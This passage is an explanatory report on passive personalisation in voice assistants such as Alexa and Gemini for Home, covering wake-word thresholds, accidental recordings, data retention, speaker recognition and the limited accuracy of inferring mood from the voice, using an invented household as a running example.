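# Passive Personalisation in Voice Assistants: What Is Stored, What It Changes, and Whether Users Can See or Stop It

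## What passive personalisation is, and how a voice assistant handles a request

A voice assistant is software that answers or acts on spoken requests in ordinary language. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri. The same assistant can run on a smart speaker, phone, television or car, though people often confuse it with the speaker itself. Most of the processing usually happens on the company's servers. Amazon (2025) reports over 600 million Alexa devices.

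Voice assistant companies keep records of what people say and do around their devices, and use these records to adjust how the assistant behaves later. Passive personalisation is any such change in the assistant's behaviour towards a person that the person did not ask for. In an example from Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, a customer discusses a preference for Thai food with Alexa, and the system may keep that preference and apply it when the customer later asks for a restaurant.

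Settings fall outside the definition because users who change one know what changed and why. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists several for its newest home assistant, including the voice, the language, the sensitivity to "Hey Google" and a content filter on the answers. Users of Alexa+, the current version of Alexa, can pick a Brief, Chill, Sweet or Sassy personality style.

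Commands to remember something also fall outside passive personalisation. According to Google, a user can tell Google Assistant to remember that the spare keys are in the kitchen cabinet, and later ask where they are. Alexa+ has a similar feature, Remember This, which stores what the user tells it as notes. But Amazon also reserves the right to use these notes to personalise the service, which makes the distinction less clear. A user who asks Alexa+ to store a fact for one purpose may therefore cause other changes to the service that they never requested.

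There are other borderline cases. At the launch of Alexa+ in February 2025, Amazon wrote that the system learns preferences "both implicitly and explicitly", by matching common patterns, sometimes asking the customer to confirm a preference, and recalling facts the customer told it to keep. Matching patterns is passive personalisation, while recalling a fact the customer asked it to keep is not. A confirmed preference falls in between, because the customer did not start the process but had a say in it. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* gives another example, in which Adele and Lionel Richie each have a song called "Hello". If Alexa plays the wrong one, the customer only has to correct it once for Alexa to choose the right one in later requests. This is a mild case of passive personalisation, because the customer asked for a different song, not for a standing rule.

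Amazon's descriptions differ on how much of this happens without the user asking. On the help page with the "Hello" example, Amazon says Alexa can remember details from earlier conversations "when specifically asked", but the Thai-food example has no such condition. BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On*, a consumer guide, describes memory across conversations as entirely opt-in, but Amazon's FAQs do not. The FAQs are the better source because they deal directly with how Amazon uses customers' data and are consistent with what the company wrote at launch about implicit learning.

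### An example household

Ruth and Daniel share one Amazon account and an Echo speaker in the kitchen, which Ruth bought and set up. Their daughter Ivy is nine, and their friend Colin sometimes stays with them. One evening in March, Ruth asks Alexa for a quick noodle recipe and mentions that she likes Thai food. Six weeks later, Daniel asks for somewhere to eat on Friday, and most of the suggestions are Thai restaurants, although nobody in the house asked Alexa to favour them.

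The family is invented, and the story extends Amazon's example by having a different person ask the second question. Amazon says only that Alexa "may" keep such a preference, so the case illustrates a practice the company describes but doesn't show how often a real smart speaker behaves this way.

### From the wake word to the stored record

The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) set out in nine steps what happens to a sentence like Ruth's. The EDPB is the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators.

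Before Ruth speaks, the smart speaker is on standby with its microphone on. A small program on the device checks a buffer of a few seconds of sound for the wake word, which makes the device start sending audio for processing. Nothing leaves the device at this stage. Google says its own speakers work the same way, processing short snippets of sound that they neither send nor save unless the software detects an activation.

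The detection program gives each sound a confidence score for how likely it is to be the wake word. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the device starts streaming audio to the server. A high threshold makes the device miss some people who say "Alexa", while a low one produces more false activations, which are recordings triggered by a sound other than the wake word. According to the EDPB, developers tend to set the device's threshold low, so that it almost never misses a real request, and then run a stricter check on the server. Amazon calls its second check "cloud verification". If the server does not find the wake word, it stops processing and ends the stream, but the device has already sent it some audio.

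Ruth did say "Alexa", so her request goes to the server, which turns the speech into text. This transcript becomes a separate record from the audio. Language software then works out her intention (to find a recipe) and fills in the variables, which engineers call slots (noodles, and something quick). A dialogue manager picks the form of the reply, which may be a question.

Some requests need a skill, which is another company's service that runs inside the assistant. In that case, the assistant sends the intention and slots to that company. Amazon may also pass on the text of the request, but not the voice recording. Finally, the system looks up whatever it needs, composes an answer, converts it to speech and returns to standby. For a request such as dimming a lamp, it sends a command to the lamp.

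The EDPB's nine steps end there and do not include storage, but personalisation depends on the record that is kept. Amazon associates requests with the customer's account. Google saves questions and commands to its newer assistant in a log called Home History, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*.

The assistant can then use old records to interpret the next request and to choose an answer. The same words can mean different things, and the EDPB notes that assistants often infer the meaning from earlier conversation, the time, the place or the person's interests. In one of the EDPB's examples, an assistant adds topic labels to a user's profile with every internet search and uses them to order the results of the next search. A "Thai food" label used in the same way would produce the list of restaurants Daniel got.

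### Three kinds of data and three uses

The records behind such a change hold three kinds of data. Stated data is what people tell the system, such as a name, a delivery address or a request. Observed data is what the system records about their behaviour, such as activity logs, device use and location. The system can collect this without anyone speaking. For example, if someone adjusts a connected thermostat by hand, Amazon may receive the new temperature and may keep a history of such changes. Inferred data is what the system concludes about people that they have not told it.

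European regulators use nearly the same division. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, distinguish data that people provide directly, data observed about them, and data derived or inferred. The EDPB calls the first group "primary" data and includes voice recordings in it. This fit is slightly awkward because a recording contains more than its speaker chose to say. The EDPB notes that a voice can carry information about the speaker's sex or age. A single recording can therefore supply a stated request, an observed time of day and an inferred age.

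Inferences are the hardest of these to notice. The Article 29 Working Party describes profiling as "often invisible" to the person concerned, because it creates new personal data that they never provided. A shop that counts its customers by age group for statistics is not profiling in this sense, because it draws no conclusion about any individual customer.

Ruth's remark shows how easily stated and inferred data are confused. She said "I like Thai food", which is true. The inferences are that she still wants it six weeks later, that it should rank above other cuisines, and that the preference applies to anyone using the account. These inferences can be wrong even when the record of what she said is accurate. Daniel, for example, may not like Thai food.

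The data has three uses. The first is to answer the request itself, for which the system needs Ruth's words only briefly. The second is to adapt the assistant's later behaviour, which is possible only if some record survives the conversation. The third is to personalise advertising. Amazon gives the example of a customer who orders paper towels through Alexa and might then get advertisements for cleaning products. Google states that it may use the text of a Google Assistant request, but not the audio recording, to personalise advertisements.

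A single spoken sentence can serve all three uses, and opting out of one does not stop the others. For example, a customer who declines interest-based advertisements from Amazon on Alexa may still receive personalised recommendations.

The EDPB instead groups personalised content with advertising, and adds two more purposes: recognising the speaker, and improving the assistant by training its models and having people review transcripts. Training matters for privacy, but it is not passive personalisation because it changes the assistant for all customers rather than adapting it to Ruth. Recognising the speaker is a means to passive personalisation, since an assistant that can tell Ruth from Daniel can treat them differently.

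### From commands to conversation

The EDPB wrote its guidelines in 2021, when home assistants worked mainly by matching commands. According to All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), developers in Alexa's early years had to guess the exact phrases people would use and maintain long lists of them, while users had to learn a set formula to reach a skill. People also wrote Alexa's jokes in advance. Daniel Rausch, Amazon's vice-president for Alexa and Echo, says in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* that comedy writers helped build a database of replies.

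Alexa+ relies instead on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Rausch says it uses over 70 models, which Amazon trains and selects for different tasks. The models work through what Amazon calls "experts", bundles of software and instructions that each handle one type of task, such as controlling lights or booking a table. Alexa+ can also chain several actions together, and Amazon gives the example of reserving a restaurant for lunch and then texting the details to a friend. By July 2026 Alexa+ was open to everyone in the United States and Canada, with early access in several other countries.

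Google is making the same move. In *Gemini for Home*, Google calls its old home assistant "a transactional tool, not a collaborative partner". The replacement runs on Google's Gemini language models and has been in early access since October 2025. Since July 2026 it has been able to follow a conversation for up to 15 minutes, according to Android Authority's *Google Home’s latest update tackles one of voice control’s biggest annoyances* (2026). Someone who has turned on the kitchen lights can say "Dim it to 50%" a few minutes later. This is hardly passive personalisation, since the speaker is continuing the same exchange and relies on the system to connect the two requests. A May 2026 update comes closer, as it lets Gemini link saved household details, such as a nanny's name, to questions about camera footage, Android Authority (2026) reported. The nanny's name can be in the household's records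 even if she has no account.

Language models widen the range of remarks that passive personalisation can use, though they did not create it, as the EDPB's example of topic labels shows. An assistant that matches commands can use a remark only if a developer has planned for it, and Ruth's aside about Thai food was not part of a request for noodles. A language model can pick out such an aside from a conversation about something else and apply it in a different setting. In Amazon's example, a customer creates a playlist for a holiday, and Alexa+ may send the music skill information from earlier talk about snorkelling gear and beaches.

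### The household's four questions

Ruth knew she was being recorded. The recording may also include Colin, or Ivy chattering at the table, because the microphone picks up whatever is audible while the channel is open. Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the system may mistake talk between people in the room for a follow-up request, so Ruth might have made her remark about Thai food to Colin rather than to the speaker.

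The EDPB sorts users into three groups. Registered users bought the device or set up the account, non-registered users knowingly talk to someone else's assistant, and accidental users activate an assistant without knowing it. Ruth is a registered user. Colin is a non-registered user when he asks for the weather. Daniel is harder to classify because he lives with the speaker and shares the account, but if Ruth alone bought the speaker and set up the account, he is a non-registered user under a strict reading.

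What the system infers, and about whom, depends on whether it can tell the adults apart. Alexa can learn to recognise a speaker through a voice ID, which is a stored model of the person's voice. Amazon says that with a voice ID, a music request brings up songs to the speaker's own taste rather than whatever the household has been playing. Without one, the system has little but the account to go by, so it can treat Ruth's taste as the whole family's. Ivy could have a voice ID too, but Amazon warns that Alexa may not always recognise a child's voice. When it doesn't, the parental controls tied to her voice do not apply.

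Anyone who can log in to the account can play back the recordings and read the transcripts and Alexa's answers. Ruth and Daniel can both do this if they have the password. Amazon's reviewers may see the exchange if it falls into the very small sample they check. Colin cannot look anything up, but he may be able to hear notes the family saved with Remember This. Amazon says these may be accessible to anyone using the device. The history would show Daniel a remark in March and a list of restaurants six weeks later, and he would have to connect the two himself.

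The four people differ in how much they can do to stop it. Ruth can delete the recording and the transcript, though Amazon may still keep preferences it drew from them. Daniel can do the same with the password, if he suspects there is something to delete. Ivy depends on her parents to act for her. Colin can keep quiet in the kitchen or ask someone to turn off the microphone. In a home with Google speakers, if one person switches to Gemini for Home, the change applies to everyone who lives there, and Google offers no way to return to the old assistant.

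## What assistants and connected devices record and keep

Ruth's remark about Thai food reached Amazon because she had just said "Alexa". Smart speakers also record when nobody has said the wake word, either because another sound triggers them by mistake or because a feature lets people talk to them without it. Cameras, ultrasound sensors and connected appliances add records that involve no speech.

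### The wake-word threshold

Whether a recording starts depends on how the detection software scores a sound. For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) reverse engineered a first-generation Echo with firmware from October 2019 and found the thresholds Amazon used. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and the Echo started streaming to Amazon when a sound scored above 0.57. It treated a score between 0.1 and 0.57 as a near miss, leaving its light off and uploading nothing. The threshold for streaming fell to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or handling a call.

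Suppose Ivy says "a lesson", which the researchers found could pass for "Alexa", and it scores 0.5. The Echo doesn't start recording in a quiet kitchen, but it does with music on, because the threshold is then lower. This is presumably because music would also reduce the score of a real "Alexa". Newer Echo models may use different thresholds.

No threshold removes both kinds of mistake, because a mumbled "Alexa" from across the room can score lower than "a lesson" spoken next to the speaker. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), who work at Samsung, measured a similar trade-off at a later stage, after the wake word has been accepted and the request transcribed. Their baseline program blocks a request when its confidence that the request wasn't meant for the assistant reaches a set level. With that level at 0.85, it blocked 55% of unintended requests, but also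 6% of genuine requests in clean audio. It blocked 21% of genuine requests with a complication such as background noise or unclear pronunciation, so a strict filter makes more of these mistakes in noisy homes. At 0.95, it blocked none of the clean genuine requests, but only 3% of the unintended ones.

The Samsung researchers then added a memory of how each user had reacted to earlier mistakes, for example by saying "stop" or ignoring the answer. The memory stays on the device and holds general patterns, such as the type of background noise, rather than audio or transcripts. At a setting of 0.90, adding the memory raised the share of unintended requests blocked from 25% to 41% and reduced the number of genuine requests blocked by mistake. At 0.85, the program blocked fewer unintended requests with the memory than without it. Some of the test cases were also used to produce the patterns, which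 inflates the results. If a company used this method, the fix for false activations would itself be a form of passive personalisation, since the assistant would adjust to a user's past reactions without being asked.

### Amazon's second check in the cloud

When the Echo starts streaming, it sends Amazon's servers the position in the audio where it detected the wake word, so that they can check it again. Schönherr and colleagues found that if the servers rejected the wake word, the Echo stopped streaming within one to two seconds. By then it had uploaded at least a second or two of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. When the servers also detected a wake word that wasn't there, the upload could easily reach ten seconds or more.

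About half of the accidental triggers in the study also got past the check on the cloud servers, though the share varied by wake word. Microsoft's check for its assistant, Cortana, let through only 8 of 197.

Amazon also uses acoustic fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of known pieces of audio, to stop its own television advertisements from waking people's speakers. The Echo in the study held 50 fingerprints, and Amazon's servers compared the audio with a larger set. The Echo also periodically reported its matches to Amazon, and the researchers warned that a company could use such reports to work out what a household watches. They found no evidence that Amazon did this.

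After both checks, the full request goes to Amazon. Echo owners could once choose to keep their voice recordings out of Amazon's cloud, but Amazon withdrew that setting, according to Washington University in St. Louis. Comparitech's *A complete guide to smart speaker privacy* dates the change to 28 March 2025 and links it to Amazon's move to generative AI. Some Echo devices can still switch lights and plugs without an internet connection, but Amazon receives the recording once the connection returns. Apple's Siri handles a larger share of requests on the device, especially on newer hardware, according to Comparitech.

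### How often speakers record by mistake

The best-known measurement of accidental activations is now six years old. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of Netflix programmes, from 12 series with over a million words of dialogue, to seven smart speakers: four Amazon Echo Dots, a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod and a Harman Kardon Invoke, which ran Cortana. They played everything twice in Boston and, without the Invoke, twice in London. A camera recorded when the speakers lit up, and the researchers compared this with network traffic and, where available, the companies' own logs. They used the subtitles to exclude activations where someone on screen had said the wake word.

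No speaker recorded constantly. Across all the programmes, the Invoke and the second-generation Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" had the most false activations, each with 0.40 an hour in Boston. The often-quoted figure of 0.95 an hour is the same Echo Dot's peak during one series, *Riverdale*.

Newspapers reported in early 2020 that speakers could record people by accident up to 19 times a day. Those reports came out before Dubois and colleagues improved their method and replaced their early findings. Their final analysis gives no daily rate, but at 0.40 false activations an hour, a household that has the television on for five hours would get about two a day from the worst speakers. This is probably a little high for a single viewing, since the count includes every distinct false activation from either of the two rounds, but the researchers could not rule out that the camera had missed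 some.

Most false activations were short, but on the HomePod and some of the Echo Dots, half lasted at least four seconds. One in ten lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod, nine seconds on the Google Home Mini and eight seconds on the Echo Dot set to "Echo". Ten seconds is long enough to record someone mentioning a medical complaint or making a remark about a colleague.

Users also can't easily tell which words to avoid. Most false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeat tests, so the same line from a programme activated the speaker only some of the time. Unclear speech seemed to increase the risk. *Narcos*, which has a lot of Spanish dialogue, caused the most false activations per word. The researchers suggest that people who speak English unclearly, or from far away, may be recorded by accident more often, though they tested television actors rather than households.

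The choice of audio greatly affects how often assistants activate by mistake. In an earlier test with audiobooks, the team recorded 63 false activations in 21 hours, according to Consumer Reports' *Smart Speakers That Listen When They Shouldn't*. The team later chose television because a book read by one narrator is a poor substitute for conversation. Schönherr and colleagues, who used television, news and speech recordings, found roughly 100 accidental triggers for "Alexa" in 13 days of audio, but fewer than ten for "Hey Siri". Six hours of noise without speech or music triggered nothing.

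Newer evidence comes from people's homes. In *Towards Real-time Voice Interaction Data Collection Monitoring and Ambient Light Privacy Notification* (2024), Le, Wang and colleagues built a browser extension that counts the records in a user's Alexa history. Seven users reported their totals. Unintended records made up between 6.5% and 25.2% of each user's history, and about 19% of all seven histories combined, or some 10,000 of 52,000 records. One participant remembered Alexa giving random responses on some of these occasions but hadn't noticed the others.

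Seven people are too few to represent Alexa's customers, and the labels came from Amazon's own software, so any false activations it missed weren't counted. A high share of false activations also doesn't mean they happen often, because someone who rarely talks to Alexa but often watches television could have a high share from only a few a week. Still, these are real histories from ordinary use, and they make it hard to dismiss false activations as rare.

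Both Google and Samsung's researchers still treat false activations as an unsolved problem. Saraswat and colleagues (2026) call them "a persistent challenge". Of the 3,667 interactions in their test set, 1,309 were unintended, but they assembled the set to test their program, so the proportion doesn't measure how often false activations happen in homes. In June 2026 Google announced that Gemini for Home had become better at filtering out accidental triggers, but McNeal's report of the announcement, *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (2026), gives no before-and-after figures.

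### Listening without a wake word

In Follow Up Mode, users don't need to repeat the wake word while the conversation stays open, which removes a safeguard. The system instead has to detect whether people are talking to Alexa or to each other.

Amazon says that joining Alexa+ switches the mode on, but leaving does not switch it off. Some customers may not have chosen to join. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reports that Amazon moved members of its paid Prime programme to the new assistant unannounced. If an automatic upgrade counts as joining, it also left these customers' microphones more open without their asking.

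On compatible Echo Show devices, which have a screen and a camera, people can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word. Amazon's *Turn Follow Up Mode On or Off* says the camera shutter must be open, the microphone must be on, and the person must be in view and facing the screen. The device therefore uses the camera, in place of the wake word, to help detect when someone is addressing it. Follow Up Mode does not work during calls or while the device plays music or video, which prevents some of the most likely mistakes. A light shows when people can speak without the wake word and when the device is sending audio, and users can turn the mode off by voice.

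Google's equivalent is Continued Conversation. McNeal reports that since the June 2026 update, a person can end it by saying "Stop" or "No thanks" after a follow-up question, and Gemini is better at ignoring background speech.

Voice assistants can record speech by accident even without a wake word. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) examined six months of requests that a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries had failed to understand. The watch has no wake word. The user touches the display to speak, or the assistant opens the microphone itself, for example after a reminder to drink water. Failures made up 6–7% of all requests. Of 3,030 different failed utterances, 71% were unintended, including radio, television and remarks to other people. These unintended utterances averaged 48 characters, compared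 with 31 for clear requests. The 71% applies only to failures, and the study does not measure Follow Up Mode.

### Presence, faces, gestures and sounds

Supported Echo devices can detect someone in the room using ultrasound and, in some cases, wifi signals. This presence detection is on by default, though the device emits ultrasound only when a feature that needs it is active. It can turn on a light when someone walks in, or change what the screen shows as they come closer. Amazon says the device does the analysis itself and sends no audio, but it does send the cloud a signal that it has detected someone. A series of these signals could show when a room is in use, even if nobody speaks. Amazon doesn't say in its description of the feature how long it keeps them.

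Echo devices with a camera send reports of similar events, such as a person standing nearby or facing the camera. Amazon uses these reports to personalise the screen, among other things. Sending a report is different from streaming images or video, which the device does during video calls and in Live View. A visible indicator shows when it is streaming. Live View lets household members watch the room remotely and is on by default on some models.

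A customer can also create a visual ID, a numerical description of their face that lets the device recognise them. When the camera detects that face, Alexa may signal the cloud to bring up the customer's reminders and news. Parents can create a visual ID for a child too. Amazon may update the description over time, and deletes it if none of the customer's devices has recognised the face for 18 months. Voiceprints, the equivalent for voices, have the same limit.

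Google's cameras have a comparable feature called Familiar Face. McNeal reports that since June 2026, Google has automatically updated a household's library of faces "to save the most recent and accurate examples". For subscribers to its Advanced plan, the software also uses clothing and other signals to identify people whose faces are not visible. Google adds the sounds it identifies, such as barking or footsteps, to the written descriptions of video events, so a camera clip can produce a text record of who was there and what noise they made.

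Hand gestures leave much less data behind. On supported Echo devices, users who have turned on Gestures can silence a timer by holding up a palm. The device recognises the gesture locally and sends no images or video to the cloud. Amazon's FAQs mention no stored record of the gesture, although the command it triggers may leave one.

Whether sound detection stores audio depends on the feature. An Echo can start an automated routine when it detects snoring or coughing during hours the user has chosen, without storing audio or sending it to the cloud. With Alexa Emergency Assist, a paid service, by contrast, a device that detects a chosen sound, such as a smoke alarm, can send a recording that the customer can play in the app. Amazon stores these recordings until the customer deletes them or a chosen time limit expires.

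Wearables take the microphone outside the home. Echo Buds and Alexa smart glasses start streaming audio when they detect the wake word or someone presses a control, and Amazon says it designed them to favour the wearer's voice. The glasses show a blue light while they stream, but Echo Buds play a tone for the wearer, so someone sitting opposite may have no way to tell that they are streaming.

### Reports from lights, locks and televisions

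When a household connects an appliance to Alexa, Amazon may receive its type, name, features, current status and history of use. Compatible appliances include lights, plugs, locks, televisions, cameras and robot vacuums. Amazon can receive this information even when nobody uses Alexa to control the appliance. If Daniel locks the front door by hand at 7:40 every morning, the lock's history may show it.

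Such records can be more revealing than a voice history. People speak to an assistant occasionally but use lights, doors and televisions all day, and the times of use alone may show when they sleep and when the house is empty. The devices record guests and children in the same way as the account holder. Amazon says these records help Alexa identify which appliance someone means if they forget its name, and improve its suggestions for automating the home.

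Customers can view the last 30 days of this history in the app and ask Amazon to send them older records. The appliance's manufacturer may also keep its own history. Even with automatic deletion switched on, Amazon may retain summaries of habits, for example that the thermostat is usually turned down at night. These summaries arguably matter most for passive personalisation, since the assistant no longer needs records of individual events once it has them.

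### How long the records last

Amazon describes automatic deletion as optional, which implies that records otherwise stay until someone deletes them. It says this explicitly only in some cases, such as for transcripts of voice requests made in its shopping app. The periods below come from Amazon.

| Record | If the customer changes nothing | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | Kept until deleted (implied) | 3 months, 18 months, or not saved |
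| Transcripts and typed requests | Kept until deleted (implied) | 3 or 18 months; 30 days if the customer chooses not to save recordings |
| History of other companies' connected devices | Kept until deleted (implied) | 3 or 18 months, though summaries may remain |
| Emergency Assist recordings | Kept until deleted (implied) | 3 or 18 months |
| Visual ID | Deleted after 18 months without recognising the face | Deletion at any time |

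The Echo still sends recordings to Amazon when a customer chooses not to save them. Amazon processes the audio, deletes it, and keeps the transcript for 30 days. Amazon groups related requests into a "chat" and counts the 30 days from the last request in it, so each follow-up question delays the deletion of the chat's earlier transcripts.

Ruth's choice of setting makes less difference than it seems. When Daniel asks about restaurants six weeks after her remark, the recording and transcript would both still exist under the three-month setting. If she had chosen not to save recordings, both would probably be gone, but Amazon might still hold the preference for Thai food as a separate record.

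Amazon keeps less audio by default from its shopping app and Alexa.com. It automatically deletes recordings of voice requests made in the shopping app, but not the transcripts. On Alexa.com, a user who taps the microphone can check the transcript before submitting it, and Amazon then deletes the audio, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Alexa+ customers who link an email account also allow Amazon to store content from their messages, such as contacts and upcoming events.

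When Schönherr and colleagues compared Google and Apple in 2020, Google, like Amazon, let customers choose to have recordings kept for 3 or 18 months. Apple stored Siri recordings for up to 24 months under a random identifier generated by the device, and promised to separate them from related data, such as location and contacts, after six months. These terms covered voice recordings, not transcripts or device history, and Google and Apple have both changed their assistants considerably since.

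## Recognising the speaker and inferring mood from the voice

Alexa must recognise a user's voice before Amazon can link a preference, such as a taste for Thai food, to that person rather than to everyone on the account. Software can also guess the user's mood from their tone in the same recording. Voice assistants already recognise individual speakers fairly accurately, but guessing mood is much less reliable, and it is far from clear that any home assistant keeps a record of users' moods.

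### From a voice to a match

Speaker recognition starts with a neural network that turns a stretch of speech into a vector, a list of numbers. Developers train the network on recordings of thousands of people until two recordings of the same person give similar vectors, whatever the person says. To create Ruth's voiceprint, the system can average the vectors from several of her recordings. *Baselines and Protocols for Household Speaker Recognition* (Sholokhov, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also describes systems that store each vector separately.

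When someone makes a request later, the system turns it into a vector too and compares it with every voiceprint in the household. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top half multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom half is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real voiceprints contain dozens or hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose Ruth's voiceprint is (0.6, 0.8) and her new request gives (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the similarity is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. If Colin's request gives (1, 0), it scores 0.6 against Ruth's voiceprint.

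The system picks the voiceprint with the highest score, but accepts the match only if the score reaches a threshold. In *HyVox* (2026), a study of a low-power recogniser for shared devices, a threshold of 0.78 gave the best balance of errors for a household of two. At that threshold, the system would file the first request under Ruth's name and treat Colin as a guest.

### How often it picks the wrong person

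As with the wake word, a higher threshold prevents more false matches but rejects Ruth more often, perhaps when she has a cold. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. At an equal error rate of 2%, the system would mistake 20 of every 1,000 requests from guests for a household member's and fail to recognise 20 of every 1,000 requests from members.

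The best recent systems have error rates below 2% in good conditions. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) report 0.35% on a standard benchmark with four-second clips. The rate rose to 1.99% when they degraded the audio in 26 ways, for example with noise or heavy compression. Short requests are probably harder still. Sholokhov and colleagues expect household requests to last one or two seconds, which gives the system less speech to work with.

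*HyVox* comes closer to a real home by simulating households with recordings of people reading aloud. It used one minute of speech from each member for the voiceprint, then tested both members and guests. The most accurate model had an equal error rate of 0.6% with two members, 1.3% with six and 2.4% with 20. The paper's own design, which trades accuracy for low power use, went from 5.5% with two members to 13.2% with 20. Errors grow with the household because a guest only has to sound like one of its members. *Improving Speaker Identification for Shared Devices by Adapting Embeddings to Speaker Subsets* (2021) also found this pattern. If the *HyVox* system kept the threshold for two people after 20 had enrolled, it would accept about a third of guest requests. Telling members apart was easier. In households of four, the most accurate model picked the right person 99.7% of the time.

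Suppose guests make 30 requests a month in Ruth's kitchen and the system falsely matches 2% of them. On average, 0.6 requests a month (30 × 0.02), or about seven a year, go into the wrong person's record. These mistakes wouldn't be spread evenly among the guests. If Colin sounds like Daniel, most of the mismatched requests will be his, and Daniel may start getting Colin's music. Companies choose their own matching thresholds, and might accept more false matches so that members don't have to repeat themselves. Even when the system correctly decides that Colin isn't a member, his requests still enter the records, since Amazon associates requests with the account whoever makes them.

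### Voiceprints without enrolment

Sholokhov and colleagues call it active enrolment when people knowingly provide voice samples, for instance by repeating the wake word. In passive enrolment, the system collects speech while people use the device, groups similar vectors together, and treats each large group as one household member. The remaining voices are probably guests. The system might then ask each member for consent to create a profile, but by then it has already separated their voice from everyone else's. It can do this without knowing anyone's name, and a label such as "speaker 2" is enough to start a record of someone's tastes.

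Either kind of voiceprint can change with use. In one method that Sholokhov and colleagues describe, each request that scores above a threshold shifts the stored voiceprint slightly:

new voiceprint = α × new vector + (1 − α) × old voiceprint

With α set to 0.1, the latest request counts for a tenth of the updated voiceprint. If the system mistakes Colin for Daniel, Daniel's voiceprint moves towards Colin's voice, which makes the same mistake more likely.

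Amazon's voice IDs count as active enrolment because customers create them, either by reading out set phrases or by teaching Alexa their voice during a conversation. Amazon updates the voice ID over time, and a skill may receive a number that lets it distinguish the people in a household. Some laws class voice IDs as biometric data. Anyone who chooses not to save voice recordings loses their voice ID, so Ruth has to choose between letting Amazon keep her recordings and having Alexa confuse her with Daniel.

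### From pitch and words to a mood label

Speaker recognition depends on the stable features of a person's voice, and mood recognition on those that change. In *MAJIC*, Srivastava, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026) list pitch, intensity (the energy in the sound, heard as loudness), speech rate and rhythm among the features that emotion affects. Anger tends to go with high arousal and sadness with low, so a slow, quiet request looks more like sadness than anger.

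A program measures such features throughout the recording, or uses features that a large speech model has learned, and summarises them in a vector. A classifier trained on clips labelled by emotion then scores each emotion and outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose Ruth says "just order the usual" slowly and quietly. The classifier might give 45% to sad, 40% to neutral and 15% to everything else. If the system keeps only the label "sad", the record doesn't show that neutral scored almost as high.

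Word choice can help software infer mood. In *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), software transcribed the speech, a language model turned the transcript into a vector, and this was combined with vectors from the sound. But words and tone can conflict. One example in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) is a soldier whose voice trembles with terror as he records loving words for his parents. A program that relied on the words would label him happy.

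### Accuracy with actors and in ordinary speech

Published accuracy figures for mood recognition often exceed 90%, but many come from tests on the same few actors used in training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) retrained models from five papers and tested them on speakers who were not in the training data. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. The largest drop, from 88% to 25%, was on a collection with only four speakers. A model built on a large pretrained speech network did much better on these new speakers, and still reached 90% on one collection. The weaker models had apparently learned much more about the actors' voices than about emotion.

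The models in this audit had learned each actor's voice from clips labelled with the correct emotion. An assistant hears the same family every day, but nobody labels Ruth's requests with her mood, so the poor results with new speakers are still relevant.

Actors also exaggerate. Srivastava and colleagues tested an existing system on people with no acting training, and it was 65% accurate, compared with 85% for actors. These people were still expressing emotions on request, so 65% may overstate the system's accuracy on spontaneous emotion.

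Recent general-purpose audio models still often misidentify emotion from the voice. *VocalAffectBench* (2026), by Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues at the company Besimple AI, tested six systems on recordings of people reading the same script in several emotions, so the words gave few clues. The best system, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, identified the right emotion out of seven in 44.3% of clips, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The six systems answered "neutral" 45% of the time, although only one clip in seven was neutral.

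Accuracy on natural speech is about as low. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues won a 2025 challenge on podcast recordings with 43.2% accuracy over eight emotions. The test had equal numbers of each emotion, according to *MATER* (2025), so guessing would give 12.5%. Emotions are less evenly spread in everyday conversation, so a program can score well by answering "neutral" almost every time. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (Yeung, He and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source models on conversations between patients, relatives and doctors. The models missed nearly all the sadness, fear, anger and surprise, yet agreed with one another 90.8% of the time. Training on acted speech may make this worse. In *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), adding clips of intense, acted sadness seemed to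 make a model confuse quieter, natural sadness with neutral speech.

In natural speech, the emotion counted as correct is usually the one most listeners thought they heard, and listeners disagree. Omidi and Hansen (2026), in *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty*, tested models on podcast clips, each labelled by at least five people. Their score, out of 100, penalises both missed emotions and false labels. One of their better models scored 33 on clips where listeners largely agreed and 18 where they disagreed most. Some of these clips probably have no single right answer, which limits how much the scores could rise with better software.

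### How many "sad" labels would be right

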